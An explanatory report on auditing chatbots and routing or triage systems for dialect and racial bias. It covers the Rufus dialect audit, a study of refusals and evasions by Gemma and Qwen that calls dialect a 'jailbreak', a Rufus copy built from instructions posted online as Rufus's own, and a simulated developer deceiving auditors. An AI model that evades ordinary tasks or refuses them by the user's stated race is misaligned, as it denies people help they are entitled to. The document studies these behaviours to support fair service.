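Typing avoids speech recognition, but a chatbot can still misunderstand a dialect. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested this on Rufus, a chatbot that answers Amazon customers' questions about products.

The researchers started with questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or said shoppers were asking. They kept the standard American originals and used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from a database compiled by linguists, to rewrite them in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less formal in steps, removing the capital letters, then the punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, or 30 for each combination of dialect and style.

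The researchers entered the prompts by hand in Amazon's app and cleared the chat history after each one. Rufus gave the same response whenever they repeated a prompt, so random variation is less of a problem here than in the paired tests of medical triage.

They scored each response in two ways. A response was "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or reported that it couldn't get the information. It was "incorrect" if it contained a false statement or, for a question about a particular product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product's page.

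Rufus gave significantly more incorrect responses to African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to standard American English. It also gave significantly more unsure responses to Indian and Singaporean English.

The largest gap Harvey and colleagues describe comes from leaving out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When product questions included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 out of 108 wrong (6%). When they left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 25 out of 36 wrong (69%). Each time, it searched for other products instead of answering from the page.

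This is an intent error like the one in the telephone example, because Rufus treated a question about one jacket as a request to see more jackets. It should be fairly easy to fix. Harvey and colleagues suggest training Rufus on common grammatical patterns like this one, which could greatly improve its answers for these users.

Typing errors made Rufus's responses worse, and the rates of unsure and incorrect responses were highest for prompts that combined a minority dialect with typing errors. In one case "OLED TVs" became "Olde TVs", and Rufus replied that they were known for their vintage look. But among prompts with typing errors, only Singaporean English had significantly more incorrect responses than standard English. With just 30 prompts in each group, the researchers could easily have missed smaller differences.

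The audit provides little evidence about Chicano English, because Multi-VALUE has few rules for it and left many of the questions unchanged. In Appalachian English, by contrast, it changed some questions so much that they no longer meant the same thing, and the researchers had to generate them again. Real customers may also write quite differently from a program's imitation of their dialect. Harvey and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who speak it. Amazon was still testing and refining Rufus at the time, so its current error rates may be different.

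The researchers also built a copy of Rufus using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and instructions posted online as Rufus's own. The copy and the original matched more than 90% of the time in whether they gave an unsure response, and the copy also gave unsure responses more often to prompts in minority dialects. Since the two run on different models, the problem probably isn't limited to Amazon's model.

### Dialect, swearing and formality

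Harvey and colleagues wrote new prompts because they distrusted the text in some earlier tests. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) is the most prominent of those tests. Hofmann and colleagues gave five language models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The models had to choose adjectives, jobs and criminal sentences for the people who wrote the tweets. The models linked African American English with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality.

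The tweets in African American English were real, but the standard versions were translations by online workers. The workers were told to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. Some also removed swear words, although the instructions said to keep nearly all of them. Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found more in the original than in its translation in over 10% of pairs. A model could therefore have reacted to swearing or informality instead of dialect.

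This criticism casts serious doubt on the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that dialect had no effect. In another study, Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers to judge the responses. The speakers found more stereotyping and condescension in responses to the minority dialects. But that study also used existing text, and neither it nor the tweet experiment tested whether a customer with a question got an answer.

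### Saying who you are

A customer's identity may also reach a chatbot directly, through an account profile or its memory of earlier conversations. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In three versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

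Of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Google's Gemma-3-12B rarely refused outright but often avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt when it already had it.

| User's message | Evasive responses |
|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 630 |
| States that he is White or Singaporean (two versions combined) | 848 |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
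| Singaporean English, no stated identity | 16 |

After adjusting for the difficulty of each sentence, Haq and Saldías estimate that stating a Black identity rather than a White one raised the chance of a refusal or evasion by 7.5 percentage points. The two messages differ by only one word, so this is good evidence that the stated race mattered.

The researchers also argue that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training, because refusals fell so sharply when users wrote in dialect instead of stating an identity in a biography. Judging by the table, most of that fall probably came from removing the biography. Users who wrote standard English without a biography also got few evasive responses, slightly fewer than users of African American English. Even the White and Singaporean biographies led to an average of 424 each, more than four times as many as no biography.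 Only Singaporean English led to clearly fewer evasive responses than standard English without a biography.

Responses to the two dialects were slightly more negative in tone. Hofmann and colleagues found a stronger contrast of this kind. Models described African Americans fairly positively when told their race but judged them harshly from dialect alone. A model can therefore avoid insulting a named group and still give its members worse help.

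In an earlier experiment that Haq and Saldías also describe, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B gave less accurate answers to users whose biographies mentioned poor English or little education, and withheld information from them more often. A company that adds customer profiles to its chatbot's instructions to personalise the service could cause the same effect without the customer knowing. But these models are old or small, and completing Wikipedia sentences about politics is very different from answering questions about a late parcel.

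### When software marks the agent's work

Bias can also affect contact centre staff. Their employers increasingly use language models to check whether they followed the rules, for example by greeting the customer. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested how 18 models scored staff, using 3,000 transcripts of real conversations. All three researchers work or worked for Observe.AI, which sells software to contact centres. Their results don't measure how any system treated customers.

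In paired tests, the researchers changed details such as the agent's name, religion or past performance and checked whether each model's yes-or-no judgement flipped. Average flip rates ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Some flips were random. DeepSeek-R1 flipped in about 11% of comparisons, but it also flipped 9% of the time when the details stayed the same. Claude 4 Sonnet's random rate was only 1.3%, so most of its flips were responses to the changed details.

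Changing only a name that suggested the agent's ethnicity flipped 6.0% of judgements on average. Adding cultural or linguistic cues, such as a few words of Spanish, raised this to 9.7%. Showing the model a manager's earlier notes about the agent, a change unrelated to identity, had the largest effect, flipping 16.4% of judgements even though the conversation was the same.

As in the triage studies, flip rates alone don't show who lost out. The comparison between models may also have favoured Claude 4 Sonnet, because the researchers used it to check that each altered transcript kept its meaning and discarded those that failed. A model that rates two transcripts as equivalent will probably score them alike. People who checked the remaining transcripts agreed that at least 98% had kept their meaning.

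Biased scores could still affect customers indirectly. A company that used them to choose which agents handle its most important calls might keep good agents with unfamiliar accents away from the callers who would understand them best. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Who reaches a person

The Rufus audit comes closest to measuring whose problem gets solved, because a shopper who asks whether a jacket is washable and gets a list of other jackets still doesn't have an answer. That shopper can read the product page or rephrase the question, but a customer trying to stop a fraudulent payment may have no other way to get help, particularly if the chatbot is the only route to an agent.

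Whether such a customer reaches an agent depends partly on how the chatbot fails. Many companies could reasonably set a chatbot to transfer anyone whose request it can't understand. An unsure response would then get the customer to a person, but a confident wrong answer wouldn't. In the Rufus audit, Indian and Singaporean English produced significantly more unsure responses and wrong answers, while African American English produced significantly more wrong answers without a significant rise in unsure responses. A chatbot that failed this way would leave some African American customers with bad answers and no transfer.

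The company might not notice, especially if it counts every conversation that ends without an agent as a problem solved. In the telephone example, it would count the 31 people in group B who hung up as successes, along with the 17 in group A. The voice system would then appear to save more work on group B's calls, when more of those callers had given up.

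## How can a routing or triage system be audited for bias?

An audit of a routing or triage system checks whether people with the same need get the same help, whatever their group. Auditors have to decide what the system should predict before they look at any data, because a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing will pass most automated checks. They then compare groups at every stage, from asking for help to getting it or giving up. Detecting a small gap can take thousands of cases from each group. Many organisations don't record race, and the usual ways of estimating it can make a gap look much larger or smaller than it is.

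### An invented support line

Suppose a US broadband company wants to know whether its phone support line serves two racial groups, A and B, equally well. A voice system and a classifier identify the reason for each call, and a model scores the call's urgency from 0 to 100. Calls that score 80 or more go to a priority queue, and the rest go to the ordinary queue. The company trained the model on past calls, labeled by whether an agent had escalated the case to a senior technician. All figures in this example are made up.

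### What the score should predict

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure based on the researchers' work with hospitals, insurers and other organisations. An organisation lists all its algorithms, screens them for bias, retrains or drops the biased ones, and has a permanent team repeat the checks. Staff may not think of a score as an algorithm, so to find them all, the researchers suggest searching databases for words such as "score", "risk" and "index".

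For each algorithm, the auditor writes down the ideal target, which is what the organisation needs to know to make its decision, and the actual target, which is the label the algorithm predicts. Staff can't always say what the label is. In one of the *Playbook*'s examples, a team calls its software a "risk engine", and the auditor finds out that it predicts cost only by reading the developer's promotional material.

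The broadband company's ideal target is the harm a customer would suffer by waiting. A household that has lost the connection its medical alarm depends on is more urgent than one with slow video. The actual target is escalation, which also depends on how callers behave. Agents may escalate more readily for people who ring repeatedly or threaten to leave. If customers in group B do these things less often, the label will understate how urgently they need help.

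Auditors can reasonably disagree about the ideal target. Obermeyer and colleagues rate the risk of label bias as high for software that predicts missed appointments, because they think a clinic should predict only voluntary absences. But predicting all missed appointments suits a clinic that just wants to know which slots will be empty. The auditor should therefore record who chose the target and why.

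### Questions to ask before collecting data

An auditor can learn a good deal from documents alone. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) provides 11 questions to guide such a review. The user defines what the model predicts and how the organisation will use it, gathers the published evidence, and then answers the questions. The questions cover six sources of bias: the label, the model's design, the people in the training data, the way staff measured inputs and outcomes, missing tests of performance by group, and how people respond to the output.

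The researchers tried the checklist on four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four raised concerns about the label, because readmission measures use of care rather than need for it. The checklist also revealed a less obvious problem with the Johns Hopkins ACG model. Its developers built it using insurance claims, but many hospitals run it on electronic health records. Those records include every prescription a doctor writes, while claims include only those that patients fill. Black patients fill a smaller share of their prescriptions, so the change of data source could affect them differently.

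Wang and colleagues cite an experiment to show why the response to a score matters. Judges read about imaginary defendants, and seeing a risk score lowered the chance that they would jail an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4% but raised it for a relatively poor one from 45.8% to 61.2%. At the broadband company, an auditor could check whether agents override low scores equally often for both groups.

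A checklist can't measure how much a model's performance differs between groups. The researchers found no studies comparing how any of the four models performed across racial or income groups, so their concerns are about what could go wrong. They rated LACE and HOSPITAL as having the most potential sources of bias and HATRIX as having the fewest, but they caution that this doesn't make HATRIX a better model.

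### Callers with the same score

The *Playbook*'s main test compares the groups' average need at each score. Because few databases record need directly, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend using several imperfect measures of it. The broadband company can test a customer's line remotely and ask technicians to judge the urgency of a random sample of calls, without telling them each caller's group or score.

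Callers who score between 70 and 79 just miss the priority queue, so errors there matter a lot:

| Callers scoring 70 to 79 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalated the case | 30% | 30% |
| Line test showed no connection | 40% | 52% |
| Technicians judged the call urgent | 35% | 46% |
| Caller rang again within a week | 18% | 25% |

At the same score, callers in group B have worse faults. A team that checked the score only against its label, escalation, would miss this, because the score is well calibrated for escalation. The line test is the most convincing evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the caller says or how an agent reacts. Repeat calls are weaker evidence, since some customers put up with a fault instead of calling back.

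The auditor should use line tests from the time of the call. Priority callers get faster repairs, so a later test would partly measure the effect of the routing decision.

For some decisions, missed cases matter more than average need. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with an emergency department that worried about the ESI's reliance on expected resource use. Doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they wouldn't want to miss, and the team looked for them in patients' records. The existing triage system caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. The team gave missed cases more weight than false alarms because a quick first assessment takes few resources.

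*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) also recommends comparing missed cases for sepsis alerts, but at a fixed alarm rate. Otherwise a hospital could miss fewer cases simply by raising more alarms, which staff might start to ignore.

### A screen that needs about 1,000 records

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a method for comparing possible labels before developers have collected much data. It trains a small neural network to compress and rebuild the records of people in each group whom a label marks as high-risk. The error falls as the network gets more records, and the shape of that curve gives an estimate of how many it needs for each group. If the label picks out similar people in both groups, the two estimates should be close.

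The researchers tested AEquity on the cost-prediction problem from the 2019 hospital study, using 1,024 records balanced by race (3% of the available data). With total cost as the label, the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This matches the earlier study, which is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which label was biased.

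AEquity requires data on each person's group, and it is useful only if the developer has a better label to compare. It also can't identify the cause of a difference. A more basic problem is that two groups can look similar under a label that has nothing to do with need. If the broadband company's customers were alike in both groups, a label based on the last digit of their account number could pass despite being useless for finding urgent faults. The company could use AEquity to decide which labels to examine first, but it would still have to compare those labels with the line tests.

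### From the fault to the repair

A good urgency score won't help people who never call or who hang up before anyone answers. The company's network detects most faults automatically, so an auditor can include customers who didn't get in touch. Suppose 10,000 customers in each group have a fault:

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contact: customers who called | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Ranking: callers put in the priority queue | 30% | 24% |
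| Wait: median time until an answer or hanging up | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Transfer: callers sent to the wrong queue first | 8% | 14% |
| Abandonment: callers who hung up | 10% | 12% |
| Resolution: callers whose fault an agent fixed | 80% | 75% |

The size of the gap depends on whom the auditor counts. Among people who spoke to an agent, the company fixed the fault for 89% of group A and 85% of group B, a gap of about 4 percentage points. Among everyone who called, the gap is 5 points. Among everyone with a fault, it is 10.5 points (48% against 37.5%), because fewer people in group B called. A satisfaction survey sent only to people who reached an agent would miss most of the gap.

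The stages also help the auditor decide where to look. The difference in transfers suggests that the voice system or classifier misunderstands group B more often. The difference in waits is harder to interpret, because group B may call at busier times. Comparing callers from the same hour would show whether the router adds to the gap. If the gap comes from the time of day instead, the company may need more evening staff.

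### Test calls in pairs

Paired tests can show whether the system responds to a caller's voice or wording. The auditor records people from both groups making the same request, then plays the recordings to the system from test accounts with identical histories. The auditor should run each call through the voice system, classifier and urgency model together because testing one part alone can miss bias in the whole, as with the teams of clinical models.

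Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 pairs. Group B's version gets the less urgent queue in 60 pairs, and group A's version does in 30. The flip rate is 9%, and the net disadvantage to group B is 3 percentage points. If flips were equally likely to disadvantage either group, a split this uneven would occur in only about 2 of 1,000 audits. The auditor should also use many speakers, and should play some recordings twice to measure random flips.

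Because the test accounts have the same history, a paired test can't detect bias that comes from differences in history. If the model ranks customers with many past escalations higher and group B's customers have fewer escalations, the system could pass every paired test and still put group B's real callers lower in the queue. Most companies would also stop test calls before they reach an agent, to avoid delaying real customers, so these tests provide little evidence about waiting times.

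### How many calls an audit needs

In the broadband example, 12% of group B's callers hung up, compared with 10% of group A's. The usual formula for the number of calls needed from each group to detect such a difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two abandonment rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an audit has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation is

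n = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.09) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,840 calls per group

Smaller gaps need many more calls. Detecting 11% against 10% would take about 14,750 per group.

The size of the smaller group usually limits what an audit can detect. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore measures the data an audit needs by the minimum number of cases from each group rather than by the total. More calls from group A would help, but even with an unlimited number of them, the company would need about 2,070 from group B to detect the 2-point difference.

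Missed urgent cases are harder to study because only urgent calls count toward the sample. If 5% of calls are urgent, collecting 3,840 urgent calls takes 76,800 calls per group. Several calls from one household provide less information than the same number from different households, so the auditor should count customers as well as calls.

Auditors should report a range for the gap between groups as well as a pass or fail. With 500 calls per group, rates of 12% and 10% give a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 5.9 percentage points, which is consistent with no gap and with a serious one. With 3,840 calls per group, the interval is 0.6 to 3.4 points.

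A fixed limit, such as failing any system with a gap above 5 points, is especially unreliable for small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that such limits didn't consistently identify unfair treatment of people who belonged to several groups at once, such as Black women. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that running the same models with different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail fairness verdicts whose confidence interval included the limit, and none of the other 43.

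Roy and colleagues point out that a clean audit result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small. They tested the second possibility using made-up patients, for whom they knew the cause of each disparity. Their diagnostic tool identified the cause in all 144 cases when they gave it the right proxy features. When they gave it the wrong ones, it missed all 48 cases that the model had caused and gave no warning.

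### When race is not on file

The simplest solution is to ask customers directly. Obermeyer and colleagues advise organisations that have chosen not to record race to start recording it if they can. The broadband company could survey a random sample of customers, tell them that answering is voluntary and won't affect their service, and keep the answers out of the routing system. The sample should include people who hung up or never called. These customers may be the least likely to reply, but the company can use its call logs to check whether people who replied had different experiences from those who didn't.

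A survey alone may need to be very large. If 20% of customers belong to group B and a third of those invited reply, getting 3,840 replies from group B takes about 57,600 invitations.

Many US organisations estimate race instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods using Bayes' rule:

P(r | surname, area) = P(r) × P(surname | r) × P(area | r) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

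Here r is a racial group and P(r) is its share of the population. Suppose 20% of the company's customers are in group B and 80% are in group A. A customer's surname belongs to 0.5% of people in group B and 0.1% of people in group A. The customer's area is home to 0.3% of group B and 0.2% of group A. The products are

Group B: 0.20 × 0.005 × 0.003 = 0.0000030

Group A: 0.80 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.0000016

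The probability that the customer belongs to group B is 3.0 / (3.0 + 1.6), or 65%.

The BISG formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, note that this is less plausible for broad racial categories. For example, people in the US "Asian" category with the surname Gupta are more likely than others in that category to live in the eastern states. McCartan and colleagues still find that BISG's probabilities are fairly accurate in practice.

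### How good guesses can give a bad answer

Even with accurate probabilities, the estimate of the gap can be wrong, depending on how the auditor combines them with what happened to each caller. One common method, thresholding, assigns each caller to their most likely group. Weighting instead counts a caller with a 65% probability of being in group B as 0.65 of a person in group B and 0.35 of a person in group A. A third method regresses the outcome on the probability.

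Suppose the company has two districts with equal numbers of callers. District 1 is 70% group A and 30% group B, and district 2 is the reverse. The auditor knows only the district, so everyone in district 2 has a 70% chance of being in group B. Consider two ways in which 8% of group A and 12% of group B could hang up:

- **Location causes the gap.** In district 1, 5% of callers hang up, and in district 2, 15% do, whatever their group.
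- **Treatment causes the gap.** In both districts, 8% of group A and 12% of group B hang up.

| Cause of the gap | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 4 points | 10 points | 4 points | 25 points |
| Treatment | 4 points | 1.6 points | 0.6 points | 4 points |

Thresholding inflates the gap in the first case because it counts district 2's group A callers, who also hang up often, as members of group B. In the second case, thresholding and weighting hide most of the difference because they mix the two groups together. The regression is accurate in the second case but badly wrong in the first because it attributes the whole difference between districts to race.

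In tests on real data, estimating race has both overstated and understated disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) used location to estimate race in about 17 million US mortgage applications that also recorded applicants' actual race. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval rates, and weighting understated them. McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on North Carolina's voter records, where the share registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between White and Black voters. The most popular method estimated a gap of only 24.1 points.

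Chen and colleagues report that US regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and that the case was controversial partly because the method appeared to overstate disparities.

Newer methods reduce the error. McCartan and colleagues developed one called BIRDiE, which compares people with different surnames in the same area, so differences between areas don't distort the result. It estimated the North Carolina gap at 48.5 points. BIRDiE assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. That could be wrong for a telephone line, because surnames within one broad racial category can indicate which language people grew up speaking, and a voice system may recognize some accents more accurately than others.

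Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, propose a regression that estimates race from surname alone. This avoids the location problem in the table, but the estimates are less precise. BISG also needs tables of how common each surname is in each racial group, which many countries lack. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes a version that instead uses lists of names associated with each group. It worked as well as standard BISG on voter records from Florida and North Carolina, and was also used to predict religious sect in Lebanon.

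The broadband company would do best to combine the two approaches. Even a small survey can check whether about 65% of the customers given a 65% probability of being in group B say they belong to it. The auditor can then estimate the gap using several methods. If the results differ widely, the auditor should report a range.

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose each group has 1,000 callers, 300 of them with urgent faults, and the router puts 300 callers from each group in the priority queue:

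| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Callers in the priority queue | 300 | 300 |
| Urgent callers in the priority queue | 240 | 180 |
| Urgent callers missed | 20% | 40% |

The router passes a test of equal selection rates, but it misses twice as many urgent callers in group B. The groups have the same number of urgent callers, so different base rates can't explain the gap. The router could also pass a paired test if it ignored callers' voices and its mistakes came from group B's less complete account records.

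Improving a system's result on one test may not improve its result on another. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, recalibrating the scores separately for each group made them more accurate but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs.

The company should therefore choose its main test before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever test it passes. It should base the choice on which mistake does the most harm. For urgent faults, the main test is probably the share of urgent callers the system misses.

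### What different auditors can find out

The company's own staff can do every part of this audit, but they may not want to find or publish a problem. Outsiders are more independent but usually see much less. An outsider who can only send requests and observe the responses has black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes this from white-box access to the model's inner workings and outside-the-box access to training data, documents and the company's own test results.

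| Can the auditor find out... | Company staff | Regulator who can demand records | Outsider with black-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| which label the model predicts? | Yes | Yes | Only if the company says |
| how great callers' needs are at each score? | Yes | Yes | No |
| how long real customers wait? | Yes | Yes | No, only how long test calls wait |
| whether a caller's voice changes the queue? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough test calls |

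For this kind of audit, the company's records are generally more useful than the model's inner workings. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models and had simulated auditors estimate the difference between each model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than seeing inside the model did. However, these models had only five inputs, and the auditors didn't have to check a label against real need. No number of queries to the broadband company's routing system would make that check possible.

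Access to the model's inner layers mattered much more in a second experiment, in which Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes gave the auditor the model's response to a different input. That access was decisive for detecting the deception. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box results show how a system behaves, but that holds only if the auditor is querying the system that customers use. Outsiders can reduce the risk of being shown a different system by calling the ordinary customer number without warning. A regulator can compare the records it receives with its own test calls.

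An organisation that buys its router from another company may have as little access to the system as an outside auditor. Runquist provides US health systems with sample contract clauses and an equity checklist to complete before they buy an AI tool. The broadband company would want a contract that requires the seller to name the label the router was trained to predict, hand over the score for every call and allow paired tests.

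### After every change

An audit describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend repeating audits on a regular schedule, and also when the data change or an organisation starts using an algorithm in a new place. For the broadband company, a new voice system, a different cutoff or a new call centre would each be a reason to test again. By running the same recordings through the old and new versions, the company could check whether an update made things worse for group B before any customer used it.

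Automatic alarms may help between audits, but they need careful tuning. Roy and colleagues tested one that adds up small changes in the gap between groups and alerts staff when the total gets too large. How often it missed real changes or raised false alarms depended far more on which set of simulated patients it monitored than on the patients' disease. The researchers conclude that a setting that works for one set of patients can't be relied on for another, so the broadband company would have to tune an alarm on its own calls.

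## Which repairs reduce the bias, and what do they cost?

Replacing a faulty label is the best-supported repair, because a model trained on the wrong outcome keeps predicting it whatever else its developers change. Developers can also change the inputs, the training, the cutoff, the queue rules or people's role, but each of these helps only with particular causes of bias. Most of the evidence comes from running models on old records. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of healthcare models. Most reported that a repair reduced bias, but none had tested one in real clinical use. Amsterdam ran one of the few well-documented live tests, on a welfare-fraud model, and abandoned the model after new disparities appeared.

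| Repair | Problem it addresses | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label | The model predicts the wrong outcome | Retraining on past records | Collecting a better outcome |
| Remove inputs | An input makes a faulty label do more damage | A proof and a re-analysis of synthetic records | Less accurate prediction of the label |
| Add race as an input | The same record means different things in different groups | Past records | Possible loss of trust |
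| Reweight or constrain the training | Past decisions or errors differ between groups | Past records, and a live pilot that failed | Usually some accuracy |
| Use separate cutoffs | The same score means different things in different groups | Past records | Accuracy, if the scores were right |
| Change the queue rules | Ranking makes one group wait longer | Simulated clinic schedules; for customer service, only reasoning | Longer waits for others, or more staff |
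| Add human review | The model lacks facts that a person can find out | Mixed results | Staff time |

### A better label

In the 2019 hospital study, predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked patients. The repair took little extra work there because the hospital already had the diagnoses on file. But researchers seldom try changing the outcome a model predicts. Only three of the 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed did so, including the hospital study.

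An organisation that has no data on a better outcome has to collect it, which takes money and time. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest starting with a small sample of people. The invented broadband company could reuse the calls that its technicians judged for the audit. There may be too few to train a new model, but the company could use them to find which version of the existing model comes closest to real need.

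### When more data makes selection worse

If a better label isn't available, removing inputs can sometimes reduce the bias. The usual advice is instead to give a model everything on file and let training give little weight to whatever doesn't help. That advice is sound when the label is right or has only random errors, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that it can fail when the label is a biased proxy.

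Adding an input to a model that predicts a recorded label can make the model worse at predicting true need. Among people with the same values for the existing inputs, this happens if the new input tends to rise with the label but fall with true need, or the reverse. It also happens if, among these people, the new input affects the prediction of the label but is unrelated to true need. These results hold when the prediction changes linearly with the new input and the developer measures accuracy by average squared error.

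A short formula shows why. Among people with the same X, let c be the change in the label for each unit of Z, b the change in true need, and V the average variance of Z. Adding Z changes the average squared error in predicting true need by

V × c × (c − 2b)

If the label is right, b equals c and the error falls. If b is zero or has the opposite sign to c, the error rises. An input can also do harm without meeting the opposite-signs condition, because when c is positive, adding Z raises the error whenever b is less than half of c.

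Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnoses, an extra $1,000 of past spending predicts $600 more spending next year but indicates only $200 more in needed care. Then c is 0.6 and b is 0.2, so a developer who wants to find the sickest patients should leave out past spending.

The difficulty is that c comes straight from the data, while b depends on an outcome that nobody recorded. The researchers illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests in one US county, using real records of later arrests but simulated later offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the predictions of offending if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record. Leaving it out made the predictions worse if they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Someone who knows how the records were produced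 has to decide which assumption is more plausible.

They also re-analysed the data from the 2019 hospital study, where a measure of need is available. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128 because it left out past spending and demographic details. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic illnesses the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

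Both models had the same faulty label, so a hospital that could obtain only cost data might still improve its selection by using less of that data. Past spending probably caused much of the harm, because it helps a model predict which of two equally ill patients will receive more care. But the researchers removed it together with the demographic details, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. They also used the public version of the data, which is synthetic.

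### The dispute over race

Race is the most disputed input. Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that doctors should use every available fact that helps to predict illness, including race. Suppose a treatment is worth having only above a certain risk. A doctor who leaves race out gives the same advice to all patients who are otherwise alike. If including race would put their risks on different sides of the threshold, that advice is wrong for some of them. Otherwise, including race doesn't change the advice. On average, then, the extra information either helps patients or makes no difference.

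Manski rejects the objection that race is a social category rather than a biological one. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of the risk comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to race. Race can also help predict an illness without causing it. He accepts that many people fear the misuse of racial data and that history gives them reason to. But he asks opponents to explain why the social benefit of leaving race out outweighs the harm to patients' care.

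His argument assumes that doctors know the risks accurately and act in each patient's interest. It also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, but in a queue it does.

Including race in a model can also correct for records that are less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southern US in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. Black participants had more colorectal cancer than White participants, but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%), and more said they didn't know. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants and made no detectable difference for Black participants. A model without race applied a single increase of 26% to everybody. It therefore gives too much weight to the absence of a reported family history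 when the patient is Black.

Adding race to the model raised the share of Black participants in the highest-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. It also made the predicted risks more accurate for both groups, but barely improved the ranking of patients within each group. Fewer than one participant in ten reported a family history, so most of the change in who ranked high probably came from Black participants' higher overall risk, not from the correction to family history. Either way, fewer Black patients would have been offered screening under a race-blind model.

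One reason to leave race out is that its use in the kidney equation kept Black patients off transplant lists for longer. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) argues that using race as a proxy for biology has led to harmful treatment, and that models should consider social and environmental factors instead. Those factors also differ among people of the same race, so measuring them directly could make predictions more accurate and less offensive.

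Leaving race out may also do patients very little harm. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, compared predictions with and without race for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. At least 95% of people got the same recommendation either way. Most people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where treatment does about as much good as harm.

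An earlier paper, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, estimated the average benefit of including race at about $1.50 a person, assuming a screening test costs $100 in money and inconvenience. Asian patients gained $7.77 on average, while Black and Hispanic patients gained almost nothing. If including race made even a few people avoid their doctor, it could easily do more harm than good.

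A faulty label strengthens the case against using race as an input. A model trained to predict spending could use race to learn that hospitals spend less on Black patients. Predicting emergency department admissions poses a similar problem, because admission is a doctor's decision. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* warns that including race could lead a model to underestimate some groups' chances of admission, and suggests that race may be more useful for auditing than for prediction.

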